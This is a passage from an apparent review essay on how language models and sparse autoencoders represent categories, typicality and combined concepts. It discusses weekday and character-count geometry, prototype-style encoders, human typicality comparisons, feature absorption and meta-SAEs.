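Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute this, mainly on the basis of experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They found the same shifts, but the largest for clock times was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the representation by similar amounts. The model does represent the time of day, but mostly outside the ring. When it completed sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", pushing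 the activation along the ring towards another day hardly changed the predicted hour, while an equally long push in a direction off the ring changed it by an hour or two.

Gupta and colleagues also moved an early-layer activation around the ring in equal steps. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. The same experiment near the last layer gave a smoother response, which they expect because late layers represent the coming output. The step-like response is therefore evidence more about how the model represents the day it has read than about how it predicts one.

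Uncertainty had a different effect. When the researchers varied how strongly sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" favoured one day, the representation mostly changed in length along a day's direction and moved little between days. So for weekdays, direction indicates the day, and length varies with how certain the text is. A half-strength "Monday" activation would then mean that the day is in doubt, even though no day is a borderline Monday.

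### Counting characters

Unlike a weekday, the number of characters in a line can take many consecutive values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters so far in the current line and compare that count with the width of earlier lines.

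Ten latents divide the range from 1 to 150 characters. Each responds most strongly to one part of the range and less on either side. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths narrow down the count. The average activation vectors for the 150 counts form a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of its variation.

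A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors stay about the same length. Neighbouring counts need some minimum distance between them because the model must distinguish 42 characters from 43. A straight line, with longer vectors for larger counts, would have been simpler, but with equal spacing from zero, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Such a range causes problems for a transformer, which repeatedly rescales its vectors.

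Although the model represents the count along a curve, a weighted sum fitted to the activations accounts for 98.5% of the count's variance. A good linear fit therefore does not show that the model stores the count as a quantity along one direction. The model's behaviour depends on the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activation in the six dimensions with the average for a different count, the model changed its decision about whether to break the line.

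These latents respond strongly to counts at the centre of their range and weakly to counts at the edges, much as people respond to typical and atypical members of a category. Each latent is still a dot product followed by a cut-off, but it behaves like a prototype because the vectors have similar lengths and the curve bends away from the latent's direction on both sides. Its activation therefore measures neither the count nor the degree to which the line has a count. A weak activation of the first latent above could mean 36 characters or 54, and only the activations of neighbouring latents can distinguish the two.

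Gurnee and colleagues found that the similarity between the vectors for two counts falls below zero as the counts get further apart, then rises again. They call this ringing and show that it follows from squeezing a curve into few dimensions. As a result, a latent that detects a count of 40 characters can also have a faint, unwanted response to a much larger count.

Researchers have found similar hill-shaped responses in openly available models. In T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, automatic labels for the latents with these responses often missed their role in counting, probably because text at the same position in a line can be about different topics.

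### The shape each design assumes

An SAE can find only categories whose shape suits its encoder. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out what the common designs assume. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a latent activates for every vector on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a category exactly only if such a boundary separates the category from everything else. In a TopK SAE, each latent activates within wedges that spread out from a point, so categories have to differ in angle. A fixed $k$ also assumes that every category needs the same number of latents.

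In the template example, suppose one category lies around (0.6, 0.8), a second around (0, 0) and a third around (1.2, 1.6). The first is midway between the others, so no single flat boundary can separate it from both. A score that falls with distance from (0.6, 0.8) can pick out the first category alone.

Hindupur and colleagues built an SAE on this principle and called it SpaDE. It replaces the dot product with the squared distance to a set of learned prototypes $w_i$:

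$$z = \mathrm{sparsemax}\big(-\lambda \|x-w_i\|^2\big)$$

Sparsemax turns the scores into non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Many of them are exactly zero, and $\lambda$ controls how many. The researchers compared designs on artificial clusters using an F1 score, which is 1 when a latent responds to all of a category and nothing else. On a cluster that no flat boundary could isolate, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored at most 0.5, while SpaDE reached 1. SpaDE also reached 1 for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial language, and for a few of ten photo classes in an image model.

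SpaDE's activations add up to 1, so they measure how near a point is to one prototype compared with the others, not how typical it is. A point far from every prototype can get an activation of 1 if one of them is clearly the nearest, so an odd item can score as high as a perfect one. Latents also compete for the shared total. If "yellow" and "shovel" each had a prototype, a yellow shovel would have to divide the total between them. Hindupur and colleagues tested only mutually exclusive categories, so their results don't show how well the design handles combinations.

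### Why an activation can be weak

Suppose the "yellow" latent has an activation of 0.3, a small fraction of its maximum. This could happen for at least three reasons, which have different consequences for combining "yellow" with "shovel".

The text may describe a borderline case, such as a mustard-coloured shovel, which some people would call yellow and others brown. Here an activation of 0.3 might be a degree of membership in the category "yellow". The weekday experiments suggest a variant in which the shovel has a clear-cut colour but the text leaves the reader uncertain what it is, as in "the shovel was probably yellow".

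The text may instead describe a small amount of something that is definitely there. A thin yellow stripe on a blue shovel is clearly yellow, but a wider stripe might raise the activation.

The activation strength may instead reflect interference from another feature. Suppose a text is about tax law, the tax-law feature has a strength of 3, and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the direction for yellow. Projecting onto the yellow direction then gives $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$, although nothing in the text has a colour. An SAE's encoder can learn to cancel some of this interference, but the Python latent's weak activations on ordinary prose suggest that some of it may remain.

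Experiments could distinguish these cases. If interference causes the activation, removing the tax-law feature should reduce it to zero, and otherwise should not change it. If the activation measures a quantity, describing a wider stripe should increase it. The model's answers about whether the mustard-coloured shovel is yellow should vary with the wording of the question, while its answers about the stripe should stay the same.

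Evidence for borderline membership is the weakest. Researchers have looked most closely at Arabic script, weekdays and character counts because these have exact definitions that a program can check, but exact definitions leave no borderline members like bookends or mustard yellow. Raising the cut-off doesn't separate the causes of weak activation, since it removes the mustard-coloured shovel and the thin stripe along with the tax law. Studies of phrases usually count every latent with an activation above zero, so they include all three.

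## Typical and atypical members inside language models

Unlike weekdays and Arabic letters, birds and furniture have atypical members. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used such categories to compare language models with people. They compiled published ratings from Rosch and from McCloskey and Glucksberg for 1,049 items in 34 categories, and took vectors for the same words from more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. The comparison needs access to a model's vectors, so it excludes closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

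They used each word's input embedding, which is the fixed vector a model looks up before any processing, and its vectors from later layers. To get the later vectors, they put each word into the sentence "This is a ..." and averaged the vectors over the word's tokens.

### Sorting items into categories

Shani and colleagues first asked whether items that people put in one category also have similar vectors. They used k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point lies near the average of its own cluster. They asked for as many clusters as there were human categories, then measured the agreement by adjusted mutual information (AMI):

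$$\mathrm{AMI} = \frac{I - E[I]}{H_{\max} - E[I]}$$

Here $I$ is how much information an item's cluster gives about its human category, $E[I]$ is the average of $I$ for random clusters of the same sizes, and $H_{\max}$ is an upper limit on $I$. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose the items are a robin, a penguin, a chair and a sofa. Two clusters that separate the birds from the furniture share one bit of information with the human categories. Random pairing produces this split a third of the time, so $E[I]$ is a third of a bit and the score is 1. Clusters that each contain one bird and one piece of furniture share no information with the human categories and score −0.5.

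The average score at each model's best layer was about 0.55. BERT-large, an early Google model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

Shani and colleagues also report an average of about 0.45 for input embeddings, but this figure is doubtful because their own table of scores for the three source datasets has no input-embedding value above 0.29. Bolik and colleagues repeated the test on eight models and got scores of 0.06 to 0.12 for input embeddings and 0.30 to 0.49 at the best layer. By those scores, most of the category structure appears only after a model has processed the word in a sentence.

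AMI weights all members of a category equally, so putting a penguin in the wrong cluster lowers the score as much as putting a robin there. A model could therefore score 0.55 whether or not it represents some members as more typical than others.

### Ranking the members

To look for a gradient, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". They compared the results with human typicality by Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ items without ties it is

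$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. If people rank five birds as robin, sparrow, eagle, chicken, penguin, and a model ranks them as eagle, chicken, robin, sparrow, penguin, four of the differences are 2 and the correlation is 0.2.

Most of the models that generate text scored below that. The table shows correlations for input embeddings.

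| Model | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.01 |

Word2Vec, a 2013 method that learns one fixed vector per word, matched human typicality judgments better than a model with 70 billion parameters. CLIP, which learned to match captions with pictures, did best on the smallest dataset. The layers that were best for clustering usually had even lower correlations with human judgments, and BERT's fell to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03.

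Shani and colleagues think that models compress categories more aggressively than people do, and lose fine distinctions as a result. Their evidence is a score that adds the information the clusters keep about individual items to the average squared distance between items and the centre of their cluster. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories. But the models' clusters came from k-means, which is designed to make this distance small, so they should score lower than almost any other grouping of the same vectors. The result therefore doesn't show that compression caused the weak typicality correlations.

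### Counting shared latents

If latents stand for properties such as "has feathers", the number that two words share should resemble Rosch and Mervis's family resemblance score, which also counts shared attributes. Bolik and colleagues therefore replaced cosine similarity with the overlap between active sets. If $S(w)$ is the active set of word $w$, the overlap (known as Jaccard similarity) is

$$J(w, w') = \frac{|S(w) \cap S(w')|}{|S(w) \cup S(w')|}$$

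If "robin" has 60 active latents, "bird" has 50, and they share 22, the overlap is 22 out of 88, or 0.25.

Overlap recovered the human categories no better than dense vectors did. At the best layer, AMI fell from 0.43 with dense vectors to 0.30 with overlap for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.30 to 0.22 for GPT-2. For Gemma 3 27B, it rose from 0.40 to 0.44 with the best of six SAEs but fell to 0.27 with the worst.

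Overlap did not track typicality either. Bolik and colleagues correlated the two separately for each category, and most correlations were close to zero, whatever the model, layer or SAE. Overlap did agree with cosine similarity between the model's own vectors at the same layer. This is partly expected because the SAE takes those vectors as input.

This result is disappointing for anyone who hoped that latents would resemble the attributes people list for birds, but the measure has two weaknesses. It ignores activation strength, so a latent that barely fires on "penguin" and fires strongly on "robin" counts equally for both. It also combines the active latents of all of a word's tokens. Suppose "penguin" is two tokens with 120 active latents between them, and it also shares 22 with "bird". Its overlap is 22 out of 148, or 0.15, which is lower than the overlap for "robin" partly because of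 how the model splits the word.

### A centre that isn't the name

Both experiments compare each item with the category's name, whereas prototype theories compare it with a summary of the members and exemplar theories compare it with the members themselves. The vector for the word "bird" may not be near the middle of the vectors for specific birds, because people use general words in different sentences from specific ones. For example, if these vectors were directions in a plane, "bird" could point at 55 degrees while the average of four specific birds pointed at about 22 degrees.

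| Word | Direction | Angle from the average | Angle from "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 20° | 2° | 35° |
| Sparrow | 15° | 7° | 40° |
| Eagle | 5° | 17° | 50° |
| Penguin | 50° | 28° | 5° |

Ranking birds by how close their vectors are to the average bird vector gives the same order as human typicality ratings, but ranking the same vectors by how close they are to the vector for the word "bird" ranks the penguin as the most typical. A low correlation between human ratings and closeness to the category name therefore can't show that a model has no prototype of its own.

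Shani and colleagues describe similarity to the category name in their text but similarity to the centre of the category in the captions of their results tables, so it is not entirely clear which they measured. In the captions, they also state that higher human scores mean *less* typical, which would make a positive correlation a sign of disagreement. They presumably reversed the scores before calculating the correlations, since they treat positive correlations as agreement.

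Another problem is that Shani and colleagues seem to have calculated one correlation across all the categories in a dataset, because the significance threshold in their tables fits the total number of items, such as 48 or 552. This can hide agreement within categories. A model might rank both birds and furniture exactly as people do, but place every bird closer to "bird" than any piece of furniture is to "furniture". With five items in each category and the same spread of human ratings, the combined correlation is only 0.49. With ten categories that don't overlap, it would be about 0.1. Bolik and colleagues treated each category separately and still found weak correlations, for dense vectors as well as for active sets. Combining categories therefore can't explain the whole result, but it makes Shani and colleagues' numbers hard to interpret as measures of how people and models differ within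 a category such as birds.

Finding a centre is not enough to show that a model has a typicality gradient, because any set of vectors has an average and some vectors are always further from it than others. Typicality is interesting in people because it predicts other things, such as how fast they classify an item and how often they change their minds about it. The corresponding test for a model is whether distance from the centre predicts its behaviour. A model has a typicality gradient if its answers to questions such as "Is a robin a bird?" and "Is a penguin a bird?" become less consistent the further the animal's vector is from the average for birds, even if people would order the birds differently.

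### Starting from descriptions

Other methods find much closer agreement with people. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B descriptions and asked it for the matching words. Each prompt began with some solved examples, such as a description of the moon followed by an arrow and "moon", and ended with a new description and an arrow. They took the model's vector at the last arrow, just before it produced the word. Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of words like "bat", which has one input embedding for both the animal and the sports equipment. With 24 examples in the prompt, the model named the right concept 89% of the time.

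Xu and colleagues then tested whether these vectors can be sorted into categories by their closeness to each category's centre. For each of 962 concepts in 23 categories, they averaged the vectors of each category's members, leaving out the concept itself, and assigned the concept to the category with the nearest average. This matched the human category for 90.6% of the concepts, compared with 77.9% for FastText, a set of fixed word vectors. However, they left out concepts that belong to more than one category, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. A rule based on similarity to individual members did about equally well, so these results, like those from people, don't show whether the categories are based on prototypes or exemplars.

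They also found gradients in the model's vectors that resemble human ratings. To rank animals by size, for example, they gave the model a prompt with one animal from each extreme and asked it to rate the others. They subtracted the smallest animal's vector from the largest animal's and compared every animal's vector with the resulting direction. Across 52 pairs of a category and a property, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. The correlation was above 0.5 for 48 pairs and lowest for the age of clothing.

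These ratings measure individual attributes, not typicality. In Hampton's account, typicality depends on an item's attributes *and* on how much weight each attribute has. A model could agree with people about how large, fast and dangerous every animal is, and still give size too much weight when judging how typical a bird is. The similarity judgments in the same paper are closer to typicality, and the model agrees with people less on those. When people chose the odd one out of three objects, the model's vectors predicted 52% of their choices. Guessing would predict 33%, and people's disagreements with one another limit any method to about 68%. The model did worst when people chose by colour or texture.

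The prompts may explain much of the contrast with Shani and colleagues. Their prompt "This is a robin" doesn't call for any judgment about birds in general, whereas Xu and colleagues named the property to rate, and Rosch told people exactly what to judge. But Xu and colleagues also used different items and, for these tests, a single large model, so nobody can attribute the difference to the prompt alone. Xu and colleagues' method would also work for typicality. A researcher could give the model a robin and a penguin as the two extremes and see whether the other birds fall between them in the order people give.

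### Corners and centres

Recent geometric accounts describe a category as a region instead of a direction. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Kiho Park and others, 2025) as showing that models can encode categories as polytopes whose arrangement mirrors relations in meaning. A polytope is a shape with flat sides and corners, such as a triangle or a cube. Every point in a convex polytope is a weighted average of its corners, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

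A region of this kind can determine membership, since a point is either inside or outside it, but its shape alone doesn't determine how typical a member is. Suppose the category of birds is a triangle whose corners are an ideal songbird, an ideal bird of prey and an ideal waterbird. A robin has weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and a gull has 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The gull is more typical if typicality means closeness to the centre of the triangle, but the robin is more typical if it means closeness to the songbird corner. People's ratings of birds fit the corner measure, but people also judged someone of average height to be the most typical member of a group of children and their fathers, which fits the centre measure.

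Fel and colleagues' own account uses corners, which they call archetypes. They studied DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained without labels, and propose that the vector for a patch of an image is a sum of several weighted averages:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j z_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1$$

The archetypes $a_{ij}$ come in groups, and $S$ is the small set of groups in use. A patch might be mostly "rabbit" in a group of animals, "brown" in a group of colours and "fluffy" in a group of textures. Fel and colleagues present this as a version of Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces, with archetypes as the prototypes.

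They also argue that transformers produce such sums naturally. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, with weights that add up to 1. The model then adds the outputs of its heads. The argument applies equally to language models, but the mathematics of attention doesn't provide the fixed archetypes that a category needs. The vectors that a head averages come from the current image or text, so they change with every input.

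Fel and colleagues describe their experiments as compatible with their account, not as proof of it. In one, they rebuilt each image's vectors from weighted averages of only ten archetypes, about as accurately as an SAE did. In another, straight lines between two vectors quickly left the region where real vectors lie. They count the second result in favour of their account, but the simplest form of the account predicts the opposite, because a sum of convex shapes is itself convex and so contains every line between two of its points. The result fits the account only if different patches use different groups of archetypes, or if real vectors fill the shape unevenly. DINOv2 may also be a special case, because its training compares images with a large set of learned prototypes.

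If the account is right, typicality has a natural maximum. A robin's weight on the songbird archetype can't exceed 1, whereas a dot product can keep growing. This matters for steering because, as Fel and colleagues point out, pushing a vector along a fixed direction can carry it past the archetype. Archetypes in the same group share a fixed total weight, so an animal that becomes more like a rabbit must become less like something else. Each group has its own total, so a patch can be fully brown and fully rabbit. This avoids the problem with SpaDE, in which "yellow" and "shovel" have to share one total. A good test of typicality must therefore first find the right group, because cosine similarity over the whole vector mixes an animal's kind with its colour and texture.

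## How sparse autoencoders store combined concepts

Much of the evidence about features in language models comes from the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction and low activity, and neither goal depends on how the network combines features. A latent can therefore stand for a combination even when the network has no single feature for it, and an SAE can hide composition that occurs in the network.

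### The cost of a blue square

Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six features. Their directions are perpendicular and have length one, and the vector for a blue square is $d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}$. An SAE could rebuild this vector exactly with a "blue" latent and a "square" latent, each with an activation of 1. It could also use one "blue square" latent, whose direction is the same sum scaled to length one. That latent needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$. The standard training penalty, known as L1, is the sum of the activations:

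$$1 + 1 = 2 \quad \text{for two latents}, \qquad \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41 \quad \text{for one}$$

The penalty therefore favours the single latent, even though the network has no "blue square" feature. The difference is smaller if the two directions overlap. With a cosine similarity of 0.5, for example, the penalty for the single latent is 1.73. A penalty that counts active latents instead of summing their activations also favours one latent over two.

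Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use coloured shapes to explain why larger SAEs combine features. They credit the example to Lewis Smith's 2024 post *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger one learns nine, one for each combination. The number of combinations grows too quickly for an SAE to have a latent for every one. Twenty colours and thirty shapes need 50 separate latents but 600 combined ones. A "blue square" latent lowers the sparsity penalty by 0.59 each time a blue square occurs, so the most frequent pairs are the most likely to get their own latents.

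Nine latents for nine coloured shapes form the kind of code that Olah contrasted with a compositional one, with a separate unit for every combination. Here the network's own code is compositional and only the SAE's is not. The composition is still visible in the latents' directions, because the colours cancel when one subtracts a circle from a square of the same colour:

$$d_{\text{blue square}} - d_{\text{blue circle}} = d_{\text{red square}} - d_{\text{red circle}}$$

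The four directions form a parallelogram, like the one formed by "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", but the sets of active latents don't reflect this structure. A blue square and a blue circle share no active latents, so by Bolik and colleagues' overlap measure they are no more alike than a blue square and a red circle.

### Splitting a category

Larger SAEs also divide categories more finely, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three in a larger SAE. Leask and colleagues describe one as responding to letters, one to digits and one to encoded ASCII text. The original latent is roughly an OR of the three new ones, whereas "blue square" is an AND of a colour and a shape.

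Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple split in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One latent responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens that start with a capital "L". To detect splits like this, they trained a classifier to recognise a word's first letter from the single best latent, then from the best two, and so on. When a split has occurred, adding the second latent typically raises the F1 score by 0.05 to 0.1. They don't consider this much of a problem, because both latents are easy to find and can be used together as a "starts with L" detector.

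### A latent for S that skips "short"

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seems to represent "starts with S" and has an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on the token "short", although the model can spell the word. A latent for "short" and its variants fires instead.

The blue-square arithmetic explains why absorption happens. The word "short" always starts with S, so the network's vector for it contains both a "short" direction and a "starts with S" direction. Using two latents would add 2 to the sparsity penalty, while using one latent that includes both directions adds 1.41. Absorption doesn't require an extra latent, because "short" never appears without the S. The general "starts with S" latent then responds to words that start with S AND are NOT "short".

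To show that the hierarchy causes this, Chanin and colleagues made artificial data from four features with perpendicular directions and trained an SAE with four latents on it. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the direction of the latent for feature 1 became a mixture of both features. The other two latents didn't change. The researchers made the data without any NOT, so the exception comes entirely from the SAE.

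The researchers also tested whether the "short" latent in Gemma carries the missing letter information. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that best predicts an initial S, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Removing the latent's contribution affected the model's spelling much more than removing any other latent's. Removing everything the latent contributed except its "starts with S" component had no significant effect. The model therefore uses the letter information in "short", even though the latent labelled "starts with S" does not fire.

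Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts a case only if the main latents don't activate at all and one other latent has by far the largest effect. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also measures partial absorption, where the main latents supply too little of the letter's direction and other latents supply some of what is missing.

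Absorption also makes it harder to interpret the low sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found in large SAEs. A "bird" latent may fail to activate on "penguin" because a "penguin" latent has absorbed the bird direction, rather than because the model treats penguins as marginal birds. The same could happen with "robin", a typical bird, if the word is frequent enough to have its own latent, so the "bird" latent's inactivity doesn't show that an item is atypical.

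### Taking latents apart

If large SAEs combine features, it should be possible to separate those features again. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2. The meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents and rebuilds each direction from about four of them on average. For instance, the latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.

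This list doesn't define Einstein, because many other scientists are famous and German, and the capital E is a property of his name. The latent for rugby similarly breaks down into sports, words starting with "R", sports leagues and references to Ireland, although something can be rugby without involving Ireland. These breakdowns resemble the attributes that Rosch and Mervis's students listed more than a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. They are still compositional in that their parts add together, but the sum only approximates the original latent. Meta-latents account for about 55% of the variation in the latents' directions.

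To test whether the breakdowns make sense, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five descriptions. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the test is somewhat circular, because the labels came partly from descriptions of the latents on which each meta-latent is active, including the correct answer. Better evidence comes from comparing the meta-latents with ordinary SAEs, which Leask and colleagues trained directly on GPT-2's activations. The meta-latents resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 units, and replacing the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from ordinary SAEs made reconstruction only slightly worse. Many latents in the large SAE therefore seem to be combinations of latents found in smaller ones.

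The smaller SAEs lack some of the information in larger ones, however. Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and checked whether reconstruction improved. Some latents added new information, such as one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the smaller SAE. Others duplicated information already there, and improved reconstruction only when they replaced similar latents in the smaller SAE. In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in an SAE half its size. Leask and colleagues conclude that no size of SAE gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

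Researchers are also trying to prevent the problem during training. Matryoshka SAEs arrange their latents in nested groups, and the smallest group must reconstruct the activations on its own. This encourages the first latents to stay general and reduces absorption and combined latents. *Tree SAE* (2026), which builds hierarchies into the SAE, measures combining by how closely each latent's direction matches its nearest neighbour. This measure is indirect because two latents can have similar directions without either being a combination.

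### Combinations missing from the training data

A latent for a combination works well as long as the same combinations keep occurring. Suppose an SAE is trained only on blue squares and red circles. It can reconstruct both perfectly with two latents, one for each. A blue circle's vector matches both latents equally, so the SAE reconstructs it as half a blue square plus half a red circle. A red square gets the same reconstruction, even though the network's vectors for the two new shapes are different.

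Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested new combinations on artificial data in which they knew the true features. In their simplest example, three features shared two dimensions. The training data paired the first feature with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. The SAE failed to recover the missing pair. A method that was given the true directions and searched for the best few features separately for each input did recover it. In larger versions with up to 10,000 features, this method still gave the right answer to a simple question about one feature for about 97% of new combinations, so the information was present in the vectors.

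An SAE could fail because its encoder selects the wrong latents or because its directions are wrong. To find out which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the SAE's directions and replaced the encoder with the slower search. This made little difference, so they attribute the failure mainly to the directions. More data didn't solve the problem. With 100 features, a method that alternates between searching for features and improving the directions recovered them almost perfectly from a thousand examples, while SAEs still did worse. But with 5,000 features this method also failed, and its directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

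The results don't show how often this happens in language models. On Gemma 2 2B, the alternating method classified texts slightly better than an SAE (95.8% against 94.6%), but those tests didn't include new combinations. No public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result with images in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They trained SAEs on pictures that didn't include tench, a kind of fish, and could still partly detect tench by combining latents learned from other categories.

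### Categories as sets of inputs

Zhang and colleagues also give the account of latents closest to classical logic. They treat a human concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. A group of latents represents the inputs that activate all of them, so combining latents works as a logical AND. Activation strength matters only for whether it passes a cut-off.

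This definition limits which categories latents can represent. A single ReLU latent has one flat boundary, but an AND of several can enclose a region if the region is convex. An AND can therefore separate a category from the rest of the data only if no other items lie inside the smallest convex region that contains the category. So an AND can't represent "not a cat" if the other items surround the cats. An OR could cover those items, but Zhang and colleagues' combinations don't include OR.

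Even with this restriction, combinations are much more useful than single latents. On artificial data, the best single ReLU latent for a cluster surrounded by others had an F1 score of 0.41, while an AND of seven latents reached 0.89. So a latent that responds to several unrelated things can still help pick out one of them by supplying part of its boundary.

Zhang and colleagues organise these sets in a concept lattice. The procedure is to start with a category, list the latents active on every member, and then find all the inputs that activate all of those latents. Suppose a "bird" latent fires on robins and penguins, and a "flies" latent fires on robins and bats. Only robins activate both, so the two latents together describe robins exactly. Penguins activate only "bird", so their narrowest description also covers robins. The lattice consists of all the sets that the procedure leaves unchanged,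 ordered from narrow to broad, with broader sets sharing fewer latents.

In Gemma 2 2B, these sets rarely matched human categories. Zhang and colleagues used 36 SAEs and about 169,000 tokens, with categories that nest exactly, such as words starting with "st" inside words starting with "s". For each category, they chose the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of its members. The latent's set approximately matched the letter category in only 5% of cases. The latent for "b", for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to represent something like "b near the start". Only 0.8% of the 58,104 pairs of nested categories stayed properly nested in the latents' sets. Many pairs shared one latent, and others had sets that overlapped without either containing the other.

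Combining latents with AND sometimes gave clearer results. Zhang and colleagues found a good description for 31% of the overlaps between two latents, but for only 1% to 4% of the sets of inputs that activated one latent and not the other. A latent for ancient names and one for outdated words overlapped on words such as "ancient" and "fossil". A latent for forms of "add" and one for sorting verbs overlapped on "add", "insert" and "delete", a group that neither latent picks out alone. Other overlaps had no apparent meaning, even where the two latents fired together 18 times as often as expected, so latents that often fire together don't necessarily represent a combined concept.

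The same data indicate that overlapping latents can cause absorption. In one SAE, the main latent for "s" didn't fire on 682 tokens that start with the letter. Of these, 306 activated a latent for the fragment "st", but that latent also fired on "estanding", which doesn't start with "s". Almost none of the latents that fired in place of a letter latent were true subcategories of it. Chanin and colleagues' artificial data show that a hierarchy is also enough to cause absorption.

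The SAE itself can also create an apparent hierarchy. In an artificial dataset with no parent and child categories, Zhang and colleagues found that the descriptions of inner clusters covered most of their outer neighbours. The positions of the latents' boundaries made the clusters look like broad and narrow categories. The set-based account finds such relations precisely, but its logic applies to the sets an SAE produces, so it doesn't show that the network computes with AND. It also can't represent typicality, because it ignores activation strength.

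### Parts of a vector and parts of a meaning

An SAE rebuilds a vector by adding up its active latents. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that this doesn't show that the latents are parts of what the vector means. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten vertical strips, many strips would be identical, and one could combine them to rebuild many words. Words that share a strip would have a shape in common, but the strip wouldn't be part of their meanings.

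Unlike strips of paper, many latents respond to things people can name, which Grindrod accepts as some evidence that they are units of meaning. He therefore looks at what they contribute to a word, using "growing" in the phrase "growing grim" from the opening paragraph of *Moby-Dick*. Only four latents in an SAE from Bricken and colleagues' work respond noticeably to "growing".

| Latent's label | Activation, as a share of the latent's maximum |
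|---|---|
| "grow" and "grown" | 45% |
| Words predicting "me", "myself" or "I" | 15% |
| Word endings with "-ing" | 12% |
| Physical verbs and verbs about the body | 8% |

Each label fits something about the word in this sentence, so the list describes well how the sentence uses "growing". But the first latent contributes nearly all of the word's core meaning, and its label is just the word itself, so the list explains almost nothing about what growing consists of. Grindrod chose the example because it was unusually clean, and more latents fire on most words. The example comes from a one-layer model with only 4,096 latents, so it can't show what larger models do.

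He therefore also looked at random samples of latents from Gemma 2 2B. These included references to roofs, air conditioning systems and aviation regulations, which don't look like the basic ingredients of other meanings. Matryoshka latents were somewhat more general, with labels such as "instances of the verb 'to be'", but they didn't look like basic ingredients either. The problem is worse in larger SAEs. The largest in one study has 34 million latents, far more than there are words, so it doesn't have to find a small set of basic meanings.

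Grindrod also raises an older problem that Fodor posed for definitions. If the meaning of "red" includes "coloured", then removing "coloured" should leave whatever distinguishes red from other colours. It is hard to say what this remainder could be, because if it already applies only to red things, "coloured" was redundant. The puzzle is stranger for vectors, because one can also remove half of a feature. Grindrod asks what it would mean to halve the "royal" part of "king", but doesn't endorse an answer.

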